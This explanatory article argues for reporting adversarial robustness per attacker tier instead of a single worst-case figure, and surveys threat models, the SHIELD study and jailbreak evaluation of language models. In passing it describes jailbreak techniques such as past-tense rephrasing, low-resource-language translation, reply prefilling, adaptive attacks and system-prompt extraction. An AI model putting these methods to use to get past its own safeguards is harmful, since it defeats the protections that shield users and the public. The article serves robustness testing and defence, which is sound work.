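# Reporting adversarial robustness by attacker tier and by risk instead of as one worst-case number

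## The single worst-case number and the case against it

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine learning system keeps working as intended when somebody chooses its inputs to make it fail. Researchers usually sum it up in one figure, the system's performance against the strongest attack they could find. Some researchers, developers and regulators would rather report a figure for each kind of attacker, or weight those figures by how likely each attacker is and how much harm would follow. They argue that one figure cannot describe how well a system withstands both a teenager who pastes a copied prompt into a chatbot and a laboratory that has a copy of the model.

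### Basic terms

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would notice nothing unusual. For example, a classifier may label a photograph of a cat as a dog after an attacker changes each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The counterpart for language models is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past the refusal training and filters that stop it from giving harmful help. Rephrasing a forbidden request in the past tense was once enough to jailbreak most leading models, according to Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*.

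A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test from an industry consortium, assumes an attacker who wants a reply that breaks the safety rules. This attacker can send a single prompt and read the answer, but cannot look inside the system or adjust the attack over several turns. Such an attacker is called black-box. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its defences and its parameters (the numbers set during training).

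An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defence. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked a language model behind a filter for statistically odd prompts. Their attack worked on 8% of harmful requests when they tuned it on the model alone, and on 88% when they used the same budget to tune it on the model and filter together.

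*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) defines the two scores that dominate the literature. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack causes the model to misclassify. Robust accuracy is the share of the whole test set that the model still classifies correctly under attack. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack flips 300 of those, the attack success rate is 33% and the robust accuracy is 60%.

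For language models, attack success rate commonly means the share of harmful goals on which at least one attempt succeeds, so it rises with the number of attempts and is close to meaningless if that number isn't reported. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the arithmetic. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% after 90 attempts.

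### A minimum, and a bound on it

Let *T* be the set of attacks that a threat model allows. Let *c*(*a*, *x*) equal 1 if the system still behaves correctly on input *x* after attack *a*, and 0 if it does not. The true worst-case robustness over *n* test inputs is

$$R^*(T) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\min_{a \in T}\, c(a, x_i).$$

The worst-case number is calculated by taking the result of the most damaging attack on each input, then averaging over all inputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, recommended this order. Suppose two attacks each break a different half of the test images. Scoring the attacks separately gives a robust accuracy of 50% for each. Taking the worst result for each image gives 0%, which is the accuracy under an attacker who can choose the attack for each image.

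Nobody can compute *R*\*(*T*) exactly for most systems of practical size, because the set of permitted attacks is too large to search. Testers run a finite collection *A* of attacks instead, and the result is the worst-case number that papers print. A minimum over fewer attacks can never be lower than the minimum over all of them:

$$\hat{R}(A) \ge R^*(T), \qquad A \subseteq T.$$

The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, which may be far lower. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high score on the standard test of image classifiers may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and the test offers no way to tell which.

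According to Chen and colleagues, a white-box score overestimates robustness in the true worst case, for the reason just given, but is a conservative estimate of robustness against attackers with less knowledge. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a system that keeps 70% robustness against white-box attack should keep at least 70% against any weaker attacker.

That inference holds only if the white-box attack is strong. Carlini and colleagues told testers that if a black-box attack outperforms a white-box one, that is a sign that something is wrong with the white-box attack. This often happens with language models, because automated white-box attacks mostly follow gradients, which are calculations of how a small change in the input changes the output, and these work poorly on text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting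 Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that people writing prompts by hand still found worse failures than the automated methods did. A white-box score from a gradient attack can therefore overstate robustness even against someone who has only a chat window.

Chen and colleagues had a related difficulty with defences that randomly mask or replace parts of the prompt. These defences showed 62% to 88% robustness under their white-box attack, but they read those figures as loose upper bounds, because randomness hampers the attacker's search without necessarily removing the weak points. A mathematical proof, or certificate, can give a lower bound, but so far only a modest one. For a detector of harmful prompts built on GPT-4o, their certificate covered changes to about two tokens (words or word fragments) on average, whereas the attack on randomised defences could use 20.

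### The case for one number

The strict standard grew out of a long run of failures. Other researchers broke most proposed defences soon after publication, many of them with existing, unmodified attacks. Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed assuming an attacker who knows how the defence works and will spend whatever time the best attack requires.

A defence that holds against the strongest attacker in a threat model also holds against every weaker one, whereas holding against a weak attacker doesn't show that it would hold against a strong one. Testing against the strongest attacker therefore spares the tester from having to predict who will attack. It is useful even if nobody does, because a determined search exposes failures that would rarely occur by chance. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, which a million random trials would have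 just under a 0.1% chance of catching. They also doubt that limits on an attacker's effort are realistic, since few attackers could run 100 steps of an attack but not 1,000.

A single number also makes it possible to compare defences. Carlini and colleagues objected to results in which defence A does better against attack X and defence B does better against attack Y, particularly when one of the attacks is weak. A report with several rows has the same problem if the rows are merely different attacks. It avoids the problem only if each row represents a different attacker and gives the result of the best attack that attacker could mount.

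Experience with language models has supported the strict view. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Its adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Those papers had mostly used old lists of attack prompts or generic searches that used little compute. Their low figures are poor evidence even about weak attackers, because weak attackers can also change a prompt that has stopped working.

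Carlini and colleagues, however, expected an evaluation of a spam detector against outside attackers to look very different from one of a self-driving car's vision system. They also granted that where attacks are unlikely and errors do little harm, robustness may not justify any loss of ordinary accuracy.

### The case against it

A worst-case score is of little use for ranking systems when they all score near zero. Chen and colleagues combined three open-weight language models with four non-random defences and ran their white-box attack on each of the twelve pairs. Eleven pairs scored 0% and one scored 2%. The three models also scored 0% with no defence, so the score could not distinguish defended models from undefended ones. Chen and colleagues add that the defences may still have practical value, since real attackers usually know less than the attacker in their tests.

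Commercial systems show the same pattern on a larger scale. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had found universal jailbreaks (techniques that work across a range of harmful requests) in every system it had tested when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A worst-case measure would rate all of these systems as failures, even though the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

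*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 study from the safety organisation FAR.AI, compares models by how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Finding one by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the study could give only a minimum cost for those two. Across all four models, the costs differed by more than a hundredfold. Reporting only whether each model was broken would put Grok and Gemini in the same class and omit how much searching had failed to break the other two.

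*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) imagines two models that are asked for a defamatory article. One complies at once, and the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. If ten attempts are allowed, both have an attack success rate of 100%. Ehghaghi and colleagues contrast this with older branches of computer security, which rate a system by its work factor, the computation an adversary needs to break it. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left effort out because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, and they doubt that a barrier counts as security if it can be broken with a few days of computing. The disagreement is partly about purpose. Needing a few days of computing may stop a casual misuser but not a government, and a worst-case figure doesn't show that difference.

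The worst-case number also leaves out how likely the attack is. It is the same whether the attack happens daily or has never happened outside a laboratory, and real attackers rarely use gradients, the main tool of white-box testing.

A single worst-case number is also less useful for comparing defences than it looks. When Scionis and colleagues varied how large a change the attacker may make to an image, 17 defences on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, moved by five places or more in the ranking. For language models, the result also depends on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases when success meant the absence of stock refusal phrases, but in 2.7% when another language model graded the answers for useful content. On one of the three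 models, 31 of 50 replies had only translated the request back into English. A table with a row for each attacker would have these same measurement problems in every row, though.

The term "worst-case" is also misleading because the number is a worst case over attacks but an average over inputs. Jung and Szyller point out that a robust accuracy of 90% doesn't show how vulnerable the easiest inputs to attack are. To look for such inputs, they gave 1% of a classifier's training images a wrong label, trained the model to resist attack, and then tried to push those images back to their true label. They succeeded on 91% of the images the model had learned to mislabel, compared with an ordinary attack success rate of 37%. The gap shows that an average can hide especially vulnerable inputs, though it probably exaggerates the danger to normal inputs, since a picture of a cat labelled as a dog in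 training still looks like a cat.

Schwinn and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that an attacker who can alter the input without limit can typically get past any defence, for instance by swapping one picture for another. They therefore consider such an attacker better suited to a sanity check than to a realistic threat model, because if a defence survives an unlimited attack, the test is probably broken. Their account of an attacker's capabilities includes computational effort, knowledge and limits on the input. The argument about unlimited attackers is stronger for language models than for images, because jailbreak tests seldom restrict the prompt. Rando and colleagues say this lack of limits is part of why language-model defences are hard to compare.

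But Schwinn and colleagues still prefer white-box testing for academic work, where the aim is lasting insight into neural networks and results that others can reproduce. Academic researchers don't have to protect a product in the near term, but a developer deciding whether to release a system does.

### Two proposals that are easy to run together

Critics of the single worst-case number propose two alternatives. Tiered reporting uses a table with one row for each attacker tier, defined by the attacker's knowledge, access and resources. Each row gives the result of the best attack available to that tier. Risk-weighted reporting combines the tiers into one expected loss. For each tier, it multiplies the expected number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm from each success, then adds the results across tiers.

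An example with invented figures shows how differently the methods can come out:

| Attacker tier | Success against system A | Success against system B | Assumed share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-box: copies published prompts, cannot test them on the target first | 2% | 20% | 90% |
| Black-box: may send 1,000 queries | 30% | 35% | 9% |
| White-box: knows the whole system | 100% | 95% | 1% |

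By the worst-case number, B is the better system, with 5% robustness to A's 0%, but A does better against the weaker attackers. If every successful attack does the same harm, A looks four times safer under the assumed shares, which give an attack success rate of 5.5% over all attempts on A and 22.1% on B. With shares of 5%, 10% and 85% instead, B looks slightly safer, with an attack success rate of 85.3% to A's 88.1%.

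The success rates in such a table come from testing, but the shares are a forecast about people, and testers cannot measure them by attacking the system. A developer can therefore publish the table without computing the sum, and readers who know their own attackers can apply their own shares. The sum, however, requires a success rate for every tier it counts. The table also still includes the worst-case number, in the white-box row.

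## Defining the attacker tiers

A table with one row per attacker is useful only if two testers who read the same row would run the same kind of test. The usual labels don't ensure this. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) complained that researchers often used the same word ("no-box", "black-box", "grey-box" or "white-box") for slightly different threat models. Instead of redefining the words again, they listed what a defender might reveal or keep secret: the model's architecture and weights, the training algorithm and training data, any randomness at test time, and whether the attacker may send queries and what those queries return.

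### One label, several attackers

"Black-box" has the widest range of meanings. In *TASO* (2025), a paper on jailbreaking, a black-box attacker sees log probabilities (the model's scores for the most likely next tokens), up to 20 for OpenAI's GPT models. In *Just Ask* (2026), a paper on extracting chatbots' hidden instructions, the attacker sees only text. The black-box attacker in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) doesn't know that the model has a defence, while the one in *ATHENA* (2020) does and also holds part of the training data. In *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (2024), Fenaux and Kerschbaum reviewed an influential paper on image classifiers in which one "black-box" attacker had the target's architecture, training data and training procedure, and lacked little besides the weights.

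The term "no-box" is used nearly as loosely. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020), the attacker cannot query the target model or access its parameters or training data. In *Adversarial Example Games* (2020), the attacker also cannot query the target, but knows its model family and has data similar to its training set.

Even the term "white-box" has no settled definition. Athalye and colleagues give their white-box attacker the architecture, the weights and the defence. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, adds the training data. It classes an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data as gray-box, so someone who steals only the weights is gray-box under NIST's definition but white-box under Athalye and colleagues'.

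### What a definition has to settle

Fenaux and Kerschbaum sort an attacker's knowledge into four categories: the model, the data, the training procedure and the defence. Knowledge in each category varies in degree. For example, an attacker may know a model's exact parameters, only its architecture, or only a list of architectures it might have. Researchers usually treat knowledge as either present or absent, according to *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023).

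Each tier's definition should state separately what the attacker knows about the defence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten methods of detecting adversarial images against three attackers. The zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists, but the name is misleading because this attacker has a full copy of the undefended classifier. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. The perfect-knowledge attacker has everything. One detector caught 98.5% of the zero-knowledge attacker's altered images of handwritten digits. The perfect-knowledge attacker evaded it every time, but had to change the images about 10% more.

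The FAIL model, from Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, has four dimensions:

- Features: which of the properties that the classifier measures does the attacker know?
- Algorithms: does the attacker know the type of model, the training method and the parameters?
- Instances: how much of the training set does the attacker have?
- Leverage: which features can the attacker change, and with what side effects?

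Their example is a commercial malware detector with a publicly known architecture and private training data. It uses some features that anyone can work out, such as a program's system calls, and some that the vendor keeps secret, such as reputation scores. None of the box labels fits an attacker facing such a system. Suciu and colleagues also used the dimensions to audit published attacks, recording whether each paper set the attacker's limits, omitted them or did not need them. A tier definition can apply the same check by giving every axis an entry, even if that entry is "irrelevant".

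NIST's list of six attacker capabilities helps define which attacks the tiers cover. It includes control over the training data, the model and the source code, and the ability to alter inputs and send queries. A report on attacks against a finished system should state that it excludes the first three, or readers may think a good score also covers sabotage during training.

The most detailed scheme for attackers without inside knowledge comes from *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), which classifies 164 attacks on image classifiers. It first separates attackers by whether they can query the target before the real attack. Someone writing malware for a victim's computer may have no way to test it on the victim's scanner, whereas a customer of a cloud service can experiment within price and rate limits. The scheme then divides attackers who can make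 queries by what the target returns: only the chosen label, confidence scores for the top few labels, or scores for every label. A face-matching tool may return only "match" or "no match", while a commercial image service usually gives scores for its top few labels.

Suya and colleagues also record how closely the attacker's own data resembles the target's training data, and whether there is enough of it to train a useful surrogate model. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that denying an attacker the training data is meaningless unless the definition also caps the number of similar samples, because an attacker with just as many of those can train much the same model. Limiting the attacker's data also leaves a gap, because an attacker who holds none can get much of its benefit by downloading a published model trained on data like the target's.

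Half of the 24 combinations in Suya and colleagues' table had no published attack. These included every case in which the attacker has plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, which they consider perhaps the most realistic situation. A tester who bases a tier on one of these cases will find few ready-made attacks, and a good score may only reflect the shortage of attacks to test with.

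Researchers disagree about whether to limit an attacker's computation. Athalye and colleagues, like Carlini and colleagues, have doubts about such limits, whereas Suya and colleagues compare attacks by running time, because a real attacker wants the most success within the time available. The two views are compatible if the tier's definition sets a limit that is plausible for a real attacker, not a tight one chosen to make the system look strong.

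Authors define skill less clearly than any other axis. *Securing Educational LLMs* (2025) grades attacks as high, medium or low in sophistication, where "medium" means several steps without "very specialised techniques or tools". Two testers could easily disagree about what is very specialised. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) defines its attacker more concretely, as an AI red-teaming agent (a program that looks for weaknesses) directed by a human researcher. The agent can change techniques and languages, hold long conversations and react to refusals, and it succeeds only if an exact secret string appears in a reply. A definition should give the attacker's experience, working hours and AI assistance, since an unskilled person with a capable agent may outperform a skilled person without one.

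### Why the tiers don't form a ladder

With so many axes, "stronger" often has no single meaning. One attacker ranks above another if it has at least as much on every axis, as a white-box attacker does compared with a black-box one. If each has more than the other on some axis, neither is stronger. Mathematicians call this a partial order because it leaves some pairs unranked.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum apply this idea to sources of information. One source dominates another if an attacker who has the first can feasibly compute the second. Parameters dominate confidence scores because an attacker who has the parameters can run the model and read its scores. Scores dominate labels because the label is the class with the highest score. An attacker can't recover the scores from a single label, so labels don't dominate scores.

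The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) describes two black-box attackers that no such rule can rank. One knows the distribution of the target's training data but can't query the target, so it can train a surrogate and prepare attacks on it but can't check whether they work on the real system. The other can check every attempt by querying the target, but starts out knowing nothing about its training or what it has learned. Which of them does more damage depends on how closely a surrogate can imitate the target and how many queries the service allows. The second attacker is probably weaker with ten queries per image, but may not be with 100,000.

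Published results aren't enough to rank these tiers in general. Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected attacks on undefended classifiers of ImageNet, a large set of photographs. An attack that used only queries and labels caused errors on 99.5% of images. Three attacks that used the training data and training procedure but no queries had average error rates of 72.4%, 79.7% and 93.5%. The attacks worked under different limits on how far they could change an image, so the higher rate with queries may not mean that queries help more. Nobody had tried the no-query attacks on defended models.

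A report may rank two tiers if one has at least as much as the other on every axis and both have the same target, goal and test of success. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) describes two tiers that meet these conditions, a "blind" and a "black-box" attacker who hold the same kind of data and differ only in that the second can send queries. The tiers in *ATHENA* don't meet them, because the zero-knowledge attacker, supposedly the weakest, has the exact parameters of the undefended model, while the black-box attacker isn't described as having them.

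A valid ranking of attackers can make some tests unnecessary. Carlini and Wagner test their limited-knowledge attacker only if the zero-knowledge attack fails and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeds, because otherwise the result follows from the ranking.

The ranking is based on what attackers could do, so measured results may contradict it. Suya and colleagues adapted a strong attack to use the top label's confidence score, but an existing attack that used only the label mostly outperformed it. An attacker who sees the score can ignore it and run the label-only attack, so the better-informed tier should be assigned the better of the two results.

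An attacker can also move between tiers. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (2022) notes that an attacker with only query access who copies the model can then attack as if in a white-box setting. A tier's definition should therefore specify what the attacker has at the start and count copying the model as part of the attack.

### An early tiered evaluation: the SHIELD study

Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) tested one defence, SHIELD, against four attackers in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*. SHIELD protects an image classifier by compressing different patches of each picture by random amounts, which tends to remove small alterations. It then takes a majority vote among four models. Its developers had tested it only against an attacker who knew the models' architecture but did not know about the defence.

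Cornelius and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 16 steps out of 255. The attacker had to make SHIELD choose the wrong label that the attacked model considered least likely. Without an attack, SHIELD classified 63.3% of pictures correctly.

| Threat model | What the attacker has | Attacks that produced the chosen label | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
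| TM-White | Architecture, weights of all four models, the defence and its settings | 64.3% | 1.7% |
| TM-Gray1 | The same, but the weights of only some of the models | Lowest with one model known, rising with each further model (shown only as a graph) | 20.3% with one model known |
| TM-Gray2 | Architecture, the defence and its settings, but no weights | 0% | 30.3% using one self-trained model, 21.4% using four |
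| TM-SHIELD | Architecture only | 0% | 38.1% |

These four attackers form a ladder, because each has everything that the one below it has. The rows also helped with a decision about how to train SHIELD's four models. SHIELD's developers had derived them all from a single parent, which left them similar to one another. When Cornelius and colleagues trained the four from scratch, the white-box success rate fell to 48.9%. Accuracy under that attack was still only 2.2%, so the change made it harder to force a particular label but did little to prevent errors.

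The zeros in the table should be read with the same caution. An attacker who needs a specific label, for example to impersonate a particular person at a face scanner, would have failed in the last two rows. But one who needs only a wrong answer would have done well, since accuracy in TM-Gray2 fell by as much as two-thirds. Attacks using four substitute models lowered accuracy almost as much as attacks using one stolen real model. Attacks designed to cause any error would probably have lowered it further, because these were aimed at one label.

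None of the four attackers could send queries. Cornelius and colleagues expected attackers with query access to succeed more often, so the zeros are weak evidence about a hosted service that anyone can query. The study also shows why a definition must identify the exact system. The original SHIELD code unintentionally cropped images during testing. This cropping contributed much of the reported robustness, and the original attacks had not accounted for it. Cornelius and colleagues left the cropping out.

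### Four definitions for a hosted image filter

Suppose a photo-sharing site uses a filter to block pictures that offer guns for sale. The site trained the filter on 500,000 of its users' photos. The filter crops each upload at random, classifies it and answers "accepted" or "blocked". The site and all the figures are invented. Some conditions apply to every tier:

- Target: version 3.2 of the filter, including the random crop and the threshold for blocking.
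- Goal: to get the filter to accept a picture that it blocks in the original form.
- Permitted changes: any edit to the picture.
- Success: the filter accepts the upload, and at least two of three reviewers who haven't seen the original recognise a gun for sale.
- Score: the share of 200 fixed pictures on which the attacker succeeds, with one scored upload per picture.

The attacker here may make any edit, whereas most research limits how far each pixel may change. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which the real attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. A strict pixel limit would exclude many such edits. Instead of applying a limit, reviewers check that buyers could still see the gun, since an attacker gains nothing from a picture that hides it.

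| | N: no-box | D: gray-box, data only | Q: black-box, queries only | W: white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Its public purpose | Its public purpose | Its public purpose | Architecture, training code and weights |
| Training data | None | All 500,000 photos with labels | None | All 500,000 photos with labels |
| Defence | Knows only that a filter exists | Knows only that a filter exists | Knows only that a filter exists | Every step and setting, but not the crop that the filter will draw |
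| Queries per picture before the scored upload | 0 | 0 | 1,000, from any number of accounts | Unlimited, on a private copy |
| Feedback | None | None | "Accepted" or "blocked" | All scores and internal values |
| Other data and models | Any public ones from outside the site, plus 100 of the site's photos | Same as N | Same as N | Same as N |
| Computing | One consumer graphics card for 24 hours | 500 hours on one data-centre graphics processor | Same as D | Same as D |
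| People | One person with no machine learning experience, 8 hours | Two people who have broken image classifiers before, 80 hours each | Same as D | Same as D |
| AI assistance | One named version of a public assistant | Same as N | Same as N | Same as N |

In the row for other data, attackers can collect any number of pictures from the web, as real attackers can, but only a limited number of photos from the site itself. Without that limit, N and Q could assemble something close to the training set, which would make them effectively the same as D. The entry on random crops follows Athalye and colleagues, whose white-box attacker knows the distribution of the random values but not the values.

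On every row, W has at least as much as any other tier, and N has no more than any other. Neither D nor Q ranks above the other, so a chart should place them side by side. N also has less skill and computing than Q, so a gap between their scores doesn't show how much the queries alone contributed. To measure that, a site should add a tier with Q's staff and hardware but no queries.

If the training photos leaked, an attacker could have both the data and the queries. This combination needs a fifth tier, because the results for D and Q don't determine how well the combined attacker would do. That attacker does at least as well as the stronger of the two, and may do far better, since it can prepare a picture on a surrogate and then use the queries to refine it.

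Athalye and colleagues would object to three of these tiers, because they hold that any convincing threat model should at least give the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. Only W gives all three. Their advice was for researchers who claim that a defence works, and the site has a different purpose. But its weaker tiers depend on secrets that may leak, so the site should always publish W's result beside the weaker tiers' results.

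### What changes for a language model

"Queries and feedback" is no longer a precise enough description of an attacker's access to a language model. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) studies attackers who train a cheap "student" model on the answers of an expensive one. It describes them by a query budget, a data budget (how many different prompts they have) and an interface profile. The profile lists what the attacker can send, what the provider does to the answer before passing it on, and what the attacker receives. It includes whether the user can write the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), set the sampling temperature, continue a conversation, or "prefill" the opening words of the model's reply.

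Libon and colleagues tested a defence that slightly corrupts a model's answers to make them poor training material. In the original evaluation, the attacker asked each question once, and the student model trained on the answers lost about 40% of its accuracy. Libon and colleagues kept the same 5,231 maths questions but allowed twice as many queries, so that the attacker could retry questions that had received wrong answers. They also deleted repetitive passages before training. At the three mildest settings of the defence, the student recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. Prefilling each reply with the word "First" added about 5 percentage points more. Combined with larger budgets, prefilling brought near-complete recovery at every setting that kept the answers useful to ordinary customers.

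Providers change these details between versions. Anthropic removed prefilling starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while DeepSeek still offered it when Libon and colleagues wrote. A tier definition therefore needs a date and a list of the interface's features. Libon and colleagues also advise testing again whenever the interface changes.

The query limit needs more care too, because a "query" could be one message or a whole conversation. *Just Ask* grants its attacker multiple queries under "practical rate limits and cost constraints", which no second tester could reproduce without a number. The test of success changes as well. An image filter either accepts a picture or doesn't, whereas somebody has to judge whether a chatbot's answer would really help a criminal. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* avoids the difficulty by planting a secret string and checking for it,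 but that works only for leaks. Rewritten for a chatbot, tier Q might read:

> The target is the public chat interface of a named model on 1 November 2026, with its filters and standard system prompt. The attacker is a team of two people who have broken chatbot safeguards before and know only the public documentation. Each person works for 80 hours, and the team has a named AI agent and 500 hours on one data-centre graphics processor. For each of 100 listed harmful requests, the team may send 1,000 messages, including refused ones, in any number of conversations and from up to five accounts. The team sees the final text but no log probabilities or reasoning, and can't edit the system prompt or prefill replies. An attempt succeeds if two experts, using a published marking guide, agree that the reply gives correct and usable help. The score is the share of requests with at least one success.

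For large language models, a tier N attacker is a person who pastes in published jailbreaks, and a tier W attacker has the system prompt and the filters as well as the weights. Tier D doesn't apply well, because the companies that build these models seldom disclose their training data. A more useful middle tier would be an attacker who has a related open-weight model or has obtained the rules that the filters apply.

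## Measuring robustness within each tier

After defining a tier, testers have to look for the best attack available to attackers in that tier. They can't know that they have found it, so the attack success rate they measure is a lower bound on what such an attacker could achieve. How close the measured rate comes to that attacker's best depends mostly on which attacks the testers try and how much effort they put into each one.

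### Fixing the terms of the test

Testers should write down the target, the requests, the budget and the criterion for success before the first attack, because anyone who can change these afterwards can usually find a version of the test that the system passes.

Testers also need two sets of requests, a development set for choosing and tuning their methods and a final set for measuring the chosen method. The method may still adapt to each final request within the budget. Without a separate final set, luck inflates the chosen method's score. If ten attacks each have a true success rate of 50% and their results are independent, the highest measured success rate on 200 requests will average about 55%.

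The budget should cover everything the attacker does, not each attack separately. If an attacker may send 1,000 queries per picture and tries three methods, the 1,000 queries must cover all three. The budget also needs a common unit. Ehghaghi and colleagues gave every attack on a language model up to ten steps, but one step of their gradient attack scored 128 candidate changes to the prompt, while one step of their template attack sent a single prompt. They therefore also converted steps into computing effort.

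For chatbots, another language model usually judges whether an attempt succeeded, and that judge makes mistakes. One of Ehghaghi and colleagues' attacks received the judge's verdict after every attempt. Such an attack can exploit the judge's errors instead of obtaining harmful answers, so a different judge, or a person, should mark the final set. In February 2026, MLCommons advised checking the judge separately for each family of attacks, because an average can hide the judge's blind spots.

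If testers know the judge's error rates, they can correct for them. Let *s* be the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate *q* and the true rate *p* are then related by

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

With *s* = 90% and *f* = 4%, a measured rate of 6% corresponds to a true rate of about 2.3%. The correction matters most for strong systems, where false alarms can outnumber real successes.

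### Choosing attacks that the tier allows

The attacks for a tier should include every attack that worked for weaker tiers and at least one tailored to the defence being tested. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues showed how much tailored attacks matter by succeeding against 12 published defences. They searched for attacks using gradients, reinforcement learning, a language model that repeatedly rewrote the most promising prompts, and a human competition. Only the gradient search needs the model's parameters, so a tester can also use the other methods for a black-box tier.

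Attackers with little knowledge can adapt too. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes earlier work in which black-box attacks became seven times less effective when the attacker overlooked the target's image preprocessing. Attacks that accounted for the preprocessing easily overcame it. A black-box attacker can often guess these steps, since many services resize or crop uploaded images.

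The choice of surrogate model matters as much. Djilani and colleagues' experiments date from December 2024, so their figures are dated, but the design is still a good template for testing a weak tier. They ran 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of models that resist white-box attacks, and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 4 steps out of 255. Most earlier tests of such attacks had used larger changes and undefended targets. Under the stricter conditions, the success rate of one of the strongest surrogate-based attacks fell from 87.39% to 2.17% against a defence from 2020.

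These low success rates partly reflect a poor choice of surrogate, so a tester who relied on them would underestimate black-box attackers. An attacker can download defended models and use them as surrogates without learning anything secret about the target. When Djilani and colleagues did so, the success rate of an attack that combines surrogates with queries rose from 1.26% to 12.55% against the most robust models. Across all attacks and targets, robust surrogates raised success rates by 6.49 percentage points on average.

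Djilani and colleagues also found that defences built to withstand strong white-box attacks held up better against black-box ones, and they suggest using white-box robustness as a proxy for black-box robustness. This is reasonable for models trained on adversarial examples, which is the kind they tested, but risky for defences that only make gradients hard to follow, because that can inflate the white-box score.

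### The nesting rule

Suppose tier 2 has everything that tier 1 has, and perhaps more. Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be the sets of complete attack procedures that the two tiers can carry out, and let *p*(*a*) be the success rate of procedure *a*. The true result of each tier is the success rate of its best procedure:

$$V_1 = \max_{a \in A_1} p(a), \qquad V_2 = \max_{a \in A_2} p(a).$$

Since *A*₁ is contained in *A*₂, a tier 2 attacker can use the best tier 1 procedure, so *V*₂ ≥ *V*₁. Under this nesting rule, an attacker who gains knowledge, access or resources can't do worse, because the attacker can ignore them.

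Measured results can break the rule, because testers run only some of the possible attacks. If the stronger tier scores lower by more than chance would explain, the testers' attacks for that tier were too weak. They should include the weaker tier's best attack in the stronger tier's test and report the higher figure. The rule applies only to tiers that can be ranked, and only if both tests use the same requests and judge.

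Ehghaghi and colleagues' results show how much this can change a conclusion. They attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with additional safety training. They used 200 harmful requests from the standard HarmBench collection and repeated each attack ten times with different random choices.

| Attack | Access it needs | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on the safety-trained version |
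|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient: adds a string of characters and adjusts it using the model's gradients | White-box | 36% | 67% |
| Iterative: a second language model rewrites the prompt after each refusal | Black-box | 98% | 75% |
| Template: wraps the request in one of eight standard disguises | Black-box | 86% | 83% |
| **Black-box tier, best attack** | | **98%** | **83%** |
| **White-box tier, best attack** | | **at least 98%** | **at least 83%** |

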